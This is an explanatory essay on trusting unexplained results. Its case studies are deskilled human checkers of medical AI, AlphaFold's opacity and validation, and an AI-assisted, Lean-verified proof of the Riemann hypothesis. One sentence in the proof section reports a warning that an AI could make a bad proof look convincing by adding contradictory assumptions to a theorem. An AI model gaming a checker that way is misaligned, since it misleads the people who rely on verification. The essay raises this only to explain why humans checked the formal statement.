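Losing practice makes checkers four times worse, but patients or customers are still far better off than if people did everything themselves. Practising on real cases also causes errors. If checkers stay practised by doing a share p of the cases alone, at the usual error rate of 10%, the total error rate is 10% × p + 0.2% × (1 − p). This exceeds 0.8%, the rate with unpractised checkers, once p is more than about 6%. If checkers must do more than about one case in 16 alone to stay sharp, it would be better to let them get rusty, at least by this count.

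People can also use the time they save for other useful work, which van de Sande and colleagues call skill reallocation. A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for polyps can concentrate on exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. The researchers see no harm in this as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when AI is absent or misleading.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a Swedish breast cancer screening trial with more than 105,000 women. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and reduced the workload of reading the images by 44%. Cancers did not surface more often between screenings. However, the people reading the images had presumably learned to do so without AI, so the trial shows how AI support works for people who already have the skill.

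The example assumes that checkers never introduce mistakes. If a checker also wrongly changes 1% of the machine's correct answers, that adds 98 errors per 10,000 cases, more than the unpractised checker lets through. In another trial that Sánchez describes, doctors diagnosing written cases scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors weren't asked to check GPT-4's answers, but the result suggests that people can make a good machine's answers worse. Sánchez also reports that people reading medical images were much less accurate when AI gave them a wrong suggestion, so even a catch rate of 90% may be optimistic.

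If the machine is unavailable for 1% of cases, and unpractised people working alone get 20% of them wrong instead of 10%, then out of 10,000 cases the unpractised team makes about 99 errors and the practised team about 30. If the unpractised team can't do those 100 cases at all, its total rises to about 180, still far below the 1,000 errors that practised people would make without the machine. Outages alone therefore rarely make it wrong to use the machine. The exception is when a few failures at the wrong moment do more harm than all the ordinary errors the machine prevents, as in an aircraft, where the work can't wait until the computer is back.

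Errors that occur together are more dangerous, particularly if the checker misses the same cases as the machine. The unpractised checker, who catches 60% of the machine's errors, might catch all 120 obvious ones and none of the 80 unusual ones. The practised checker catches all the obvious errors and 60 of the unusual ones. If the unusual cases become ten times as common, perhaps because a hospital starts treating a different group of patients, the unpractised checker misses 800 errors and the practised one 200. Although neither the machine nor the checker has changed, the team with the unpractised checker is now almost as bad as people working alone.

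A second opinion may not help if both hospitals use the same machine and their doctors have stopped forming their own opinions. Two doctors who each miss 10% of cases independently will both miss only 1%. But if the machine misses 2% of cases, the second hospital will miss the same 2%.

Accepting some loss of skill is therefore reasonable when errors are scattered, the work can wait, and people could relearn the skill before they badly need it. The last condition is easier to meet when people have lost a skill than when they never learned it, because a rusty doctor may need weeks of practice, while a new one needs years of training and someone to train her. van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods with AI switched off and to measure performance with and without it separately, which is close to what Bainbridge proposed for plant operators. Hospitals may have to enforce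 the periods without AI, since 35% of the people who were supposed to work without it in the first pilot for Shen and Tamkin's experiment used it anyway.

Someone also has to know that the machine's error rate is 2%. In colonoscopy, a laboratory can examine the growths that doctors remove, and missed cancers are eventually found. A new design or theory has no such record, and if the people who could have judged it never learned how, they can't estimate the risk they are accepting.

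## Protein structure prediction: relying on results without an explanation

Proteins carry out most of the tasks in living cells, and what a protein does depends largely on its shape. A protein starts as a chain of small molecules called amino acids, typically several hundred of them, and folds into a three-dimensional structure. A laboratory may need months or years to determine one structure. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts structures without an experiment, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Biologists who use it have taken the third step in the worry, because they rely on its results though nobody can follow how the network gets from a given chain to a shape. Laboratories had already determined many structures and can determine more, so biologists can check how accurate the predictions have been.

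### The shape and the folding

In 1972, the chemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that the DNA encoding a protein should fully determine its final shape (Fortune, 2025). If so, people ought to be able to work out the shape from the amino acid sequence alone. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, describe two obstacles that prevented this for decades. A chain of just 100 amino acids can take more than 10¹⁰⁰ shapes, far too many to try. Even with a list of candidates, nobody had a formula good enough to tell the right shape from wrong ones that scored almost as well.

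AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in late 2020, avoids both obstacles by learning from examples, mainly structures that laboratories had determined. A user enters a sequence, and the program collects similar sequences from other species. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes together with a mutation in the other, so these sequences contain clues to the protein's shape. The program then outputs positions for the protein's atoms and a confidence score for each amino acid.

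*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes what the network learned as "a powerful implicit mapping" from sequences to shapes. This mapping is not a theory of folding, because it gives the protein's final shape but doesn't explain how the chain reaches it, including which parts fold first and what pulls them together. Similarly, someone who has seen thousands of origami models might recognise from the creases in a flat sheet that it makes a crane, without being able to fold one.

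People often need to know only a protein's shape. A chemist designing a drug to fit a pocket on a protein has to know where the pocket is, not how it formed. But some proteins switch between two stable shapes, and AlphaFold 2 by default predicts only one. *Classifying Metamorphic versus Single-Fold Proteins with Statistical Learning and AlphaFold2* (2025) traces this to the model's training, which paired each sequence with a single structure. Someone who understood folding might be able to tell from the sequence that a second shape was possible, but AlphaFold's users have to find that out some other way.

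### How AlphaFold estimates its own accuracy

The confidence score is an estimate of how well a prediction would agree with an experiment. Once somebody has the experimental structure, the actual agreement is easy to calculate:

1. List the atoms near a given amino acid in the experimental structure and measure the distances between them.
2. Measure the same distances in the predicted structure.
3. Work out what share of the distances agree to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), and average the four shares.

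Suppose a prediction gets five of ten distances wrong by 0.3 ångströms, two by 0.8, one by 1.5, one by 3 and one by 6. The shares are then 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and the score is their average, 72.5 out of 100.

*Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains that part of the network learns during training to predict this score from the network's internal numbers. It can then estimate the score for a new protein without comparing the prediction to an experimental structure. DeepMind's team labels scores of 90 or more as very high confidence, 70 to 90 as high, 50 to 70 as low and anything below 50 as very low.

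AlphaFold's estimates of its own accuracy would be of little use if nobody had checked them. For *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, AlphaFold's developers held out 10,215 recently determined protein chains, about 2.8 million amino acids in all, and found that the estimates matched the real scores well.

*Fold or flop* points out that the score reflects only local accuracy, so two halves of a protein can each score 95 and still sit at the wrong angle to each other. A low score may mean either that the network failed or that the stretch of protein has no fixed shape to predict.

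### Blind tests and laboratory experiments

The main independent test of structure prediction is CASP, a competition held every two years. Participants receive the sequences of proteins whose structures are still unreleased and predict those structures. According to Hill and Stein's *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026), AlphaFold 2 in 2020 came close to the accuracy of experiments, which surprised many people in the field.

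This is a strong test, since nobody can adjust a program to answers they haven't seen. But CASP and the check of the confidence score could only use proteins with an experimental structure, and these are not a random sample. Of the roughly 530,000 proteins that Mohnen and Gans studied, fewer than 5% had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. Laboratories choose proteins that matter for some disease or drug, and prefer ones that are easy to handle. Even the Protein Structure Initiative, an American programme that ran from 2000 to 2017 with optimised methods, published structures for fewer than 3% of its chosen targets. People who rely on predictions for proteins that nobody has managed to purify or crystallise are partly trusting that these proteins resemble the ones with known structures.

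The experiments are also becoming less independent of the predictions. In X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal of the protein and record how it scatters X-rays. This gives the strength of the scattered waves but not their phases (how far along its cycle each wave is), and researchers need both to reconstruct the shape. They usually estimate the phases from the known structure of a related protein. Hill and Stein see a sharp rise since AlphaFold appeared in the use of such methods for proteins with no similar experimental structure, for which researchers can now start from a prediction. A badly wrong prediction won't fit the X-ray data, but small errors may be harder to notice, and developers could then train a later version of AlphaFold on them as if they were correct.

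Despite these gaps, the predictions are widely available and used. DeepMind's public database holds more than 200 million. Google DeepMind (2025) counts over 35,000 papers that cite AlphaFold and over 200,000 that used elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods. These are the company's own figures, and the second must include a lot of indirect use. The measured gain in productivity is smaller than AlphaFold's fame would suggest. A study by Innovation Growth Lab (2025), supported by Google DeepMind, links AlphaFold 2 to 2.5% more publications for individual researchers and 5.1% more for laboratories.

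Hill and Stein found that the rate at which laboratories determine protein structures by experiment has hardly changed since 2021, although a single structure can cost $100,000 or more. They suggest that researchers may not trust the predictions enough yet, or that experts with secure jobs prefer to go on doing what they trained for. Experiments done for the second reason might waste money, but they maintain the skill that people need to check AlphaFold.

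### When people may rely on an opaque model

AlphaFold is epistemically opaque in Humphreys's sense, and philosophers disagree about how much that matters. Ortmann's view is the most relaxed. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) summarises it as the claim that people can rely on AI once its reliability has been established. People trust thermometers and specialists on the same basis.

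The philosopher Eamon Duede reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023). He separates coming up with a claim from justifying it. A neural network can point researchers to a promising idea, and if they then establish the idea by ordinary means, it doesn't matter that nobody can understand how the network produced it. This argument applies to a biologist who uses a predicted structure to choose the next mutation to test in the laboratory, but not to someone who treats the prediction itself as the finding. With over 200 million predictions in a database, many people will treat them that way.

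Emily Sullivan, also a philosopher, argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that when a model fails to help us understand the world, the reason is usually "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about. She considers opacity alone a much smaller problem. Doctors already know that how a mole looks is related to skin cancer, so there is good evidence linking a network that classifies photographs of moles to the disease. There is no such evidence for a network meant to infer sexual orientation from faces, even if it scores well on tests.

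By Sullivan's test, AlphaFold does well on the shapes of ordinary proteins. There is good reason to think that sequence determines shape, and predictions can be checked against thousands of measurements. The link is weaker for proteins with two stable shapes, and the clues from evolution are missing for proteins without known relatives. There is hardly any link for the process of folding, since the network's internal steps need not resemble anything that happens in a cell. The test is more useful than an appeal to reliability alone because it helps people judge how far a track record extends to a new case.

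In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warn that scientists who have come to trust such tools may think they understand something more deeply than they do because a tool predicts it well. They may also think they are exploring every possible question when they are exploring only those that suit the tool. If a whole field uses the same tools, fewer people are left who would notice these mistakes.

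A biologist who trusts a predicted structure and knows that she can't explain the folding has no illusion of understanding it, so their warning doesn't count against relying on AlphaFold as such. But the public discussion of AlphaFold does give the warning some support. When experts announced that the "protein folding problem" had been solved, they meant that the final shape could be predicted. Anyone who took the phrase literally would have concluded that scientists now know how proteins fold.

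### Whether AI narrows the questions scientists ask

The other half of Messeri and Crockett's warning is about which questions people choose, which researchers can measure. The largest such study of the natural sciences is Hao, Xu and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which Nature published in 2026. They used a language model to search 41.3 million papers published since 1980 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, and identified 310,957 (0.75%) that used AI.

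To measure the range of topics, they turned each paper into an embedding of 768 numbers and calculated how wide a region a sample of papers covered. Samples of AI papers covered a region 4.63% narrower than samples of other papers, and the difference appeared in all six sciences. Papers that built on the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other, so researchers gathered around a popular result without responding to one another's work. Scientists used AI on topics with plenty of data. Those who used it published 3.02 times as many papers as other scientists and received 4.84 times as many citations, so each of them has a good reason to keep using it.

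The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers. AI papers are less than 1% of the total, so science as a whole has not become 4.63% narrower. Some of the gap may come from wording, because papers that describe neural networks will resemble each other a little even if one is about earthquakes and another about tumours. A comparison with papers that share some other method, such as electron microscopy, would help to settle this. Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish cause and effect, and most of their data come from before the spread of chatbots.

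*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) used a different method on 227 million works from all fields and also found AI-based research concentrated in a few topics. In most fields, journals also retracted it more often. In apparent contrast, *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) found that, among more than a million publications, those using AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity, measured by combining novelty with citations. Papers that applied existing AI tools mostly combined known ideas in unusual ways and were less likely to introduce new terms.

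Both can be true. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, individual stories became more novel while also becoming more similar to one another. The result for creativity also depends partly on citations, and Castro-Torres and colleagues think AI papers receive more of them than they deserve. On balance, research topics do seem to have become modestly more concentrated, but nobody has shown that this has prevented any particular discovery.

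AlphaFold allows a closer look, because researchers can see which proteins people studied before and after its release.

| Kind of work | Change after AlphaFold | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research on proteins with no earlier structure, relative to proteins that had one | Up 15–40% | Hill and Stein |
| Early drug research on the same proteins | No detectable change | Hill and Stein |
| New experimental structures of well-predicted proteins | Up 41% | Mohnen and Gans |
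| Follow-up structures of proteins that already had one | Up 64% | Mohnen and Gans |
| First structures of proteins that had none | No increase | Mohnen and Gans |
| Structures with a new type of fold | Less common | Mohnen and Gans |

The 41% can be consistent with the finding that the total number of experiments hardly changed. Mohnen and Gans compare proteins that AlphaFold predicts well with proteins that it predicts badly, so laboratories could produce this result just by moving from one group to the other. Both papers are recent drafts, and the question is still open. Hill and Stein cite a study by Qian in which researchers moved away from well-predicted proteins. According to DeepMind, the Innovation Growth Lab found that AlphaFold users submit over 40% more novel structures. This comparison is the weakest, because highly productive structural biologists were more likely to take up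 AlphaFold.

AlphaFold seems to have broadened research for biologists who only need a rough structure, because they can now study proteins they used to leave alone. But it seems to have narrowed the work of those who determine structures by experiment. They appear to be doing more work close to what they already know, such as recording how a familiar protein changes shape or binds to a drug. This work is valuable, and AlphaFold can't replace it, but it adds few unfamiliar structures, which are the ones most needed for testing the predictions and would be the most useful for training later programs.

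### The objection that science is always losing understanding

One could reasonably respond that scientists have never understood most of what they use. Few physicists can derive the results that their instruments rely on, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistics software does. Scientists have coped with these gaps in their understanding as their fields specialised, so perhaps they will cope with AlphaFold too.

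Heidari and Mohseni give two replies to this objection. First, they write, when scientists stopped doing a task themselves, understanding of it usually passed to other people, such as toolmakers, specialists and teachers, whom anyone could question. AI can take over a task without any person holding that understanding. Second, earlier tools automated single steps and left people to judge the results, while AI can perform the whole cycle of research, including the criticism through which people would otherwise find its mistakes.

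The first reply is right about statistics software, because somebody wrote the program and can explain the formulas. It fits AlphaFold less well. Biologists had no explanation of how a given sequence produces its shape for AlphaFold to displace. They could determine the shape by experiment, and they still can. Some understanding did pass to the toolmakers too, since DeepMind's engineers know how they built and trained the network and where it tends to fail, though they can't explain an individual prediction.

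Science also used unexplained results long before AI. Heidari and Mohseni mention that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, and still use lithium this way. Nobody had the explanation in those cases either. Patients were reasonably safe because doctors could observe what the drugs did. This suggests that an unexplained result is tolerable as long as people can watch its effects and stop using it.

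The second reply is therefore the stronger one. AlphaFold makes predictions, but people decide which proteins to study, run the experiments and argue about the outcome. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, similarly distinguishes AlphaFold, which he considers an advanced instrument, from systems that form hypotheses and plan research by themselves. He fears that such systems will produce theories that predict accurately but that no scientist can extend or argue about, so that people need AI to explain them too. People can still notice errors with anaesthesia, lithium and AlphaFold, but they could lose the means to do so if machines also did the checking.

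Understanding could be lost gradually. If a prediction costs almost nothing and an experiment costs $100,000, a university may hire fewer people who can do the experiment and train fewer students to replace them. In Hao and colleagues' data, AI papers had an average of 1.99 junior scientists (people who had not yet led a project), compared with 2.89 on other papers. This does not show that anyone is missing out on training, because juniors on AI papers led their own projects sooner, and fields that use AI may need smaller teams. The figure is still worth tracking, because Heidari and Mohseni's claim that understanding will pass to no one depends on whether young scientists keep learning to do the work.

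Heidari and Mohseni also reply to Ortmann that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but that understanding is an aim of science in its own right. This may well be true, but it only means that biologists have unfinished work, and it doesn't make it wrong to rely on AlphaFold. Heidari and Mohseni themselves would let people use a result that nobody understands, provided it is labelled as such and someone is paid to explain it.

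### Why experiments have to continue

They propose the label "verified but not yet understood" for such results. Most AlphaFold predictions have not even been verified, although researchers have tested the method on many proteins. A computer can easily check an individual formal proof line by line, but no program can do the same for a claim about nature. Even when AlphaFold gives a structure a high confidence score, researchers have to make physical measurements to find out whether the protein really has that shape.

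Measuring 200 million structures at $100,000 each would cost $20 trillion, so people can check only a sample. A random sample of a thousand would cost about $100 million and would give a fair estimate of the error rate if laboratories could get results for every protein in it. The Protein Structure Initiative's experience suggests that they would get results for only a small fraction, mostly the proteins that are easiest to study.

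Trust in AlphaFold thus depends on people who can still purify a protein, grow a crystal and recognise when the data don't fit the prediction. They also need to work on unfamiliar proteins, but individual laboratories have little reason to do so, since a structure close to known ones is easier to obtain and more likely to be immediately useful. The Protein Structure Initiative dealt with the same problem by choosing targets from large protein families in which nobody had yet determined a structure. A similar public programme today would also test AlphaFold on the kinds of protein for which its predictions have been checked least.

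## The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians can settle a question for good with a proof, whereas biologists can test a predicted protein structure only by measuring the real protein. For most of history, a proof was an argument that another mathematician could read from beginning to end. In 1976, however, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken at the University of Illinois used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem. If any map needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map, and they showed that it would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. The computer took more than a thousand hours to check that any five-colour map containing one of these arrangements could be turned into a smaller map that also needed five colours. This contradicts the assumption that the original map was the smallest, so no map needs five colours.

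The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem changes what a proof is. Mathematicians expect a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person can go through all of it. Nobody could do this with Appel and Haken's calculations. People believed the theorem because a machine had printed a result, which is more like an experiment than a deduction. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who trust a genius called Simon so much that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, although people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

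Mathematicians had already accepted proofs too long for any single reader, such as the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry that fills well over 10,000 journal pages. But people had written and read those pages, so mathematicians depended on colleagues they could question, as the physicists in Hardwig's example do. Nobody had read the computer's part of the four-colour proof. MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* points out that Gonthier's formal version came 29 years after the original. The formal version made the result more trustworthy but no easier to survey.

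Human referees have limits too. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that no way of stacking equal-sized balls is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Twelve referees spent four years on it and said they were 99% sure it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. Hales started a project in 2003 to check the proof by computer and finished it in 2014.

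### What the Riemann hypothesis claims

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, are whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. They become rarer as numbers grow, and Carl Friedrich Gauss found a formula that estimates how many there are up to any given size. Up to a million, it gives about 78,627, while the true number is 78,498, according to Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*. The Riemann hypothesis implies that this estimate is never far off. If π(x) is the number of primes up to x and li(x) is the estimate, then for every x above 2,657,

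|π(x) − li(x)| < √x × ln(x) / 8π

The π on the right is the ordinary number π (3.14159…). For a million, the limit on the error is about 550, and the actual error is 129. For a trillion, the limit is about 1.1 million, which is tiny compared with the 37.6 billion primes up to that point.

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of a function now called the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …

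Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Clear Hurdle in Quest to Decode Primes* (2022) explains that s can be a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part. Where the sum has no finite value, mathematicians use an extended definition. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. Each of these zeros adds a wave-like error to the estimate of how many primes there are up to x, and the error grows faster if the real part is larger. A zero with real part 0.8 would allow errors that grow roughly like x to the power of 0.8 instead of the square root of x. Computers had confirmed the pattern for trillions of zeros, but there are infinitely many, so showing that it holds for all of them required a proof.

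### Alpöge's note

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website. In it, he wrote that he believed he had discovered a proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Their timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November.

The starting point was Sergei Stepanov's method for a related problem, counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov constructs a polynomial for which every solution is a zero of high multiplicity, meaning that it counts several times, as 3 counts twice in (x − 3)². A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros counted in this way, so if each solution counts m times, there are at most d/m solutions.

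Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity. Alpöge had recognised Stepanov's method without multiplicity in a result that OpenAI published. He writes that he found the right simplified setting and guided the work from there to the real problem. Claude then proposed imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain would have about √X links, so a sum up to a trillion would need about a million. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

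Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", and that Claude had far outpaced him near the end. Claude compiled the timeline, and Alpöge warned that his paraphrases of its more technical entries might make no sense. He published the proof in Lean but no mathematical paper.

We have only Alpöge's word for who contributed what, and he works for Anthropic, which sells Claude. He announced the proof a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, though he denied the cynical explanation of the timing. Menow's *Claude face à Riemann* points out that the published documents contain no procedure that an outsider could repeat with an ordinary subscription. It is therefore uncertain how to divide the credit, but the proof's correctness doesn't depend on that.

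People who delegate invention usually still judge the result. Adrian Thompson, for example, tested his evolved circuit himself. Alpöge set the goal and much of the direction, but he could not judge the finished argument, so a computer program had to check it. He says "youthful foolish stubbornness" had kept him from ever mastering the theory that Claude used most heavily, so this is not a case of deskilling.

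### How Lean checks a proof

Lean has a large part that turns shorthand into complete logical steps and a small part, called the kernel, that checks every step against fixed rules. De Moura (2025), who created Lean, uses odd numbers as his first example in a talk about it. A number n is odd if there is a whole number k such that n = 2k + 1. Suppose someone wants to prove that the square of an odd number is also odd. The square is 4k² + 4k + 1, so she has to supply a whole number that gives this result when doubled and increased by 1. The kernel confirms that 2k² + 2k works, but rejects the proof if she mistypes it as 2k² + k.

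The kernel checks 2k² + 2k the same way whether a person or an AI proposed it. A mistake in the large part of Lean is also fairly harmless, since the kernel will reject a faulty step. The danger is a bug in the kernel itself, and Lean has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have responded by writing versions of the kernel in several programming languages, because the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

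Several checkers offer less protection if the mistake lies in the logic they all follow. To address this, two of the programs that accepted Alpöge's proof, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People still have to trust the software that checked those guarantees, so Tymoczko was right that an element of experience remains. But mathematicians in 1976 had to trust a program written for one theorem, while the Lean kernel has checked a whole library of mathematics and is small enough for a person to read.

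### Why people had to check the statement

A kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but it doesn't check that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis. If someone had wrongly defined the zeta function so that it was never zero, "all the other zeros have real part 1/2" would be true but worthless. Rute (2025) warned on a Lean discussion forum that an AI could make a bad proof look convincing by adding contradictory assumptions to a theorem. Anything can be proved from the assumption that some number is larger than itself.

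Alpöge used the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, instead of writing his own. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that statement before the proof existed. In words, it is that if ζ(s) = 0, s is not a negative even number, and s is not 1 (where the function has no value), then the real part of s is 1/2. People read this statement and the definitions behind it themselves, without having to read the 17 million lines of the proof.

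According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), volunteers also cross-checked the proof by combining it with earlier work in Lean to derive Robin's inequality, which is known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Under this inequality, the sum of the divisors of every whole number n above 5,040 is less than e^γ × n × ln(ln n), where e^γ is about 1.781. For example, the divisors of 10,080 add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,878. The inequality does not involve the zeta function, so a mistake in Mathlib's definition of that function would not affect the inequality's statement.

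### What the Lean and Mathlib groups certified

On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement certifying that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), a non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library, endorsed it. They had checked four things:

- The formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis.
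- The code compiles, which means that Lean can process all of it without errors.
- The theorem at the end of the code is that statement and not a weaker one.
- The proof of the theorem is valid.

These points closely match four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published nine days earlier for judging any such claim. Dozens of people independently compiled the code and got the same proof file, according to TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*. The checkers then worked on an exported copy that could not run any harmful instructions hidden in the original.

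The certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge's code contains four more theorems, which extend the result to related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. His note had also expressed the hope of going further, but the code does not prove anything beyond these theorems. The four theorems passed separate checks, which Andrew Sutherland of MIT documented. When the groups issued the certificate, some of the slowest checks were still running, and Buzzard was waiting for one of them. No check rejected the proof, and Sutherland put the chance that anything was wrong at "approximately zero". By the standards of mathematics this is very strong evidence, probably stronger than for many published proofs that two or three referees have read.

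### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge's files contained 17,374,215 lines of code, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). One program, con-leche, checked the exported proof in three minutes and 15 seconds. Spending ten seconds on each line would take a person about 48,000 hours, or 24 years of full-time work.

Much of the code had nothing to do with the new idea. Volunteers who mapped it found that the final argument took up only 6.6%, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. The rest built the tools the argument needed, including a lot of established theory that nobody had yet written in Lean. The volunteers tried to remove everything the main theorems didn't use, but this would have shortened the code by only about 8%, and their reduced version never compiled.

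Alpöge's note claimed that a version of the proof in ordinary language had run to more than 250,000 pages. On 23 November, he wrote on X that this was a joke and apologised. Ten days later, MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) still treated the figure as real. Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the actual length as 60,000 pages but cites no source.

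On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two much shorter versions of the proof, with all the code and documentation written by Claude. Sernau explained that they replaced definitions with their full contents, which produced one long argument. They looked for shortcuts that the boundaries between files had hidden, then put the material back into definitions. Some parts needed completely new arguments.

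| Version | Lines of code | Time at ten seconds a line |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's original | 17.4 million | About 48,000 hours |
| Written to be readable | About 300,000 | About 833 hours |
| Written to be short | About 76,000 | About 211 hours |

Head Topics' *Riemann hypothesis* gives the lengths of the two shorter versions as about 477,000 and 113,000 lines, including comments and blank lines. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished running checks on the compact version on 26 November and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

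Someone could read the compact version in 211 hours, or a little over five working weeks. The version written for readers is about four times the length because it includes explanations and intermediate steps. If the only aim had been fewer lines, the result might have been harder to follow.

### Who can follow the argument

Rubinstein also wrote an account of the mathematics, with help from the AI systems Claude, Codex and Gemini. A version dated 22 November has 265 pages and gives no readable proof for several intermediate results. The Czech technology site Root.cz reports that he divides the basic argument into 15 steps. One main idea is to construct objects that are both highly divisible and limited in size.

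A simple example shows why this combination is useful. A whole number divisible by 2²⁰ is either zero or at least 1,048,576 in size. If we also know that its size is less than a million, it must be zero, even though we never calculated it. The actual proof uses much more complicated objects, and most of the difficulty lies in showing that they are divisible in this way.

Two longer accounts in ordinary mathematical language have 1,155 and 1,687 pages. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki prepared the shorter one, and a project called rh-lean-roadmap published the other. Both accounts link their argument to the Lean code, so readers can look up the checked version of a step. AI did much of the writing, and by 30 November no independent person had reviewed either account in full.

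On 2 December, the Berkeley mathematician Olga Holtz published a six-page note, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026). MeteoWeb reported that she had finally made the discovery accessible, but Holtz says in the abstract that she does not derive one of the bounds the argument needs. The note may well show how the end of the proof works, but a reader can't confirm the hypothesis from it alone.

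By early December, no mathematician appears to have publicly claimed to understand the whole proof. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote shortly after the announcement that the proof was very likely correct but that no human understood it yet. Alpöge was still trying to understand it himself. Some people probably understand large parts of it by now, and two weeks is not long for a proof of this importance. Head Topics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* reports that Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, expected that mathematicians could shorten a readable version to under 10,000 pages, and perhaps under 1,000.

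Proofs have become much shorter before. In 1799, Paolo Ruffini published 500 pages in which he nearly proved that there is no general formula for solving equations of the fifth degree. Most mathematicians ignored them. Twenty-five years later, Niels Henrik Abel published a complete proof in six pages.

### Why reading a proof is not enough

A person could spend the 211 hours, agree with every line and still not understand why the Riemann hypothesis is true. The sums of odd numbers from Boden's example show how this can happen. We want to prove that the first n odd numbers always add up to n². This is clear for n = 1. If it holds for n, the next odd number is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², so it also holds for n + 1. Anyone who knows a little algebra can check this proof, and it leaves no doubt that the claim is true.

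We can also picture a square with n dots on each side. To make each side one dot longer, we add n dots along one side, n along an adjacent side and one in the corner, or 2n + 1 in total. Each odd number is therefore the number of dots in an L-shaped border around the previous square. This picture suggests building up a cube in the same way. Its layers need 1, 7, 19 and 37 dots, which add up to 64, or 4³. Someone who had checked only the algebra could have found this too, but the algebra doesn't suggest looking for it.

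Verification gives us the first kind of knowledge but not automatically the second. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) states that proofs also turn patterns into general principles and expose the conditions on which a conclusion depends. A mathematician who understands Alpöge's proof should be able to say which of its conditions she could relax, why similar ideas failed in the past, and what would go wrong if a single zero were off the critical line. She wouldn't have to remember all 76,000 lines, because people who understand a proof usually remember a few ideas and can reconstruct the rest.

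Using the method on a new problem would test people's understanding better than reading the proof. On 29 November, the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the proof to a wider family of zeta functions. An independent check found that the new code compiled but assumed three theorems from the literature, which someone still had to compare with the published versions. If a machine produced the extension, even a complete one would not show that people understand the method.

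### Certainty without an explanation

Many commentators concluded that a result can be certain even when nobody knows why it holds. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard making the same point: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

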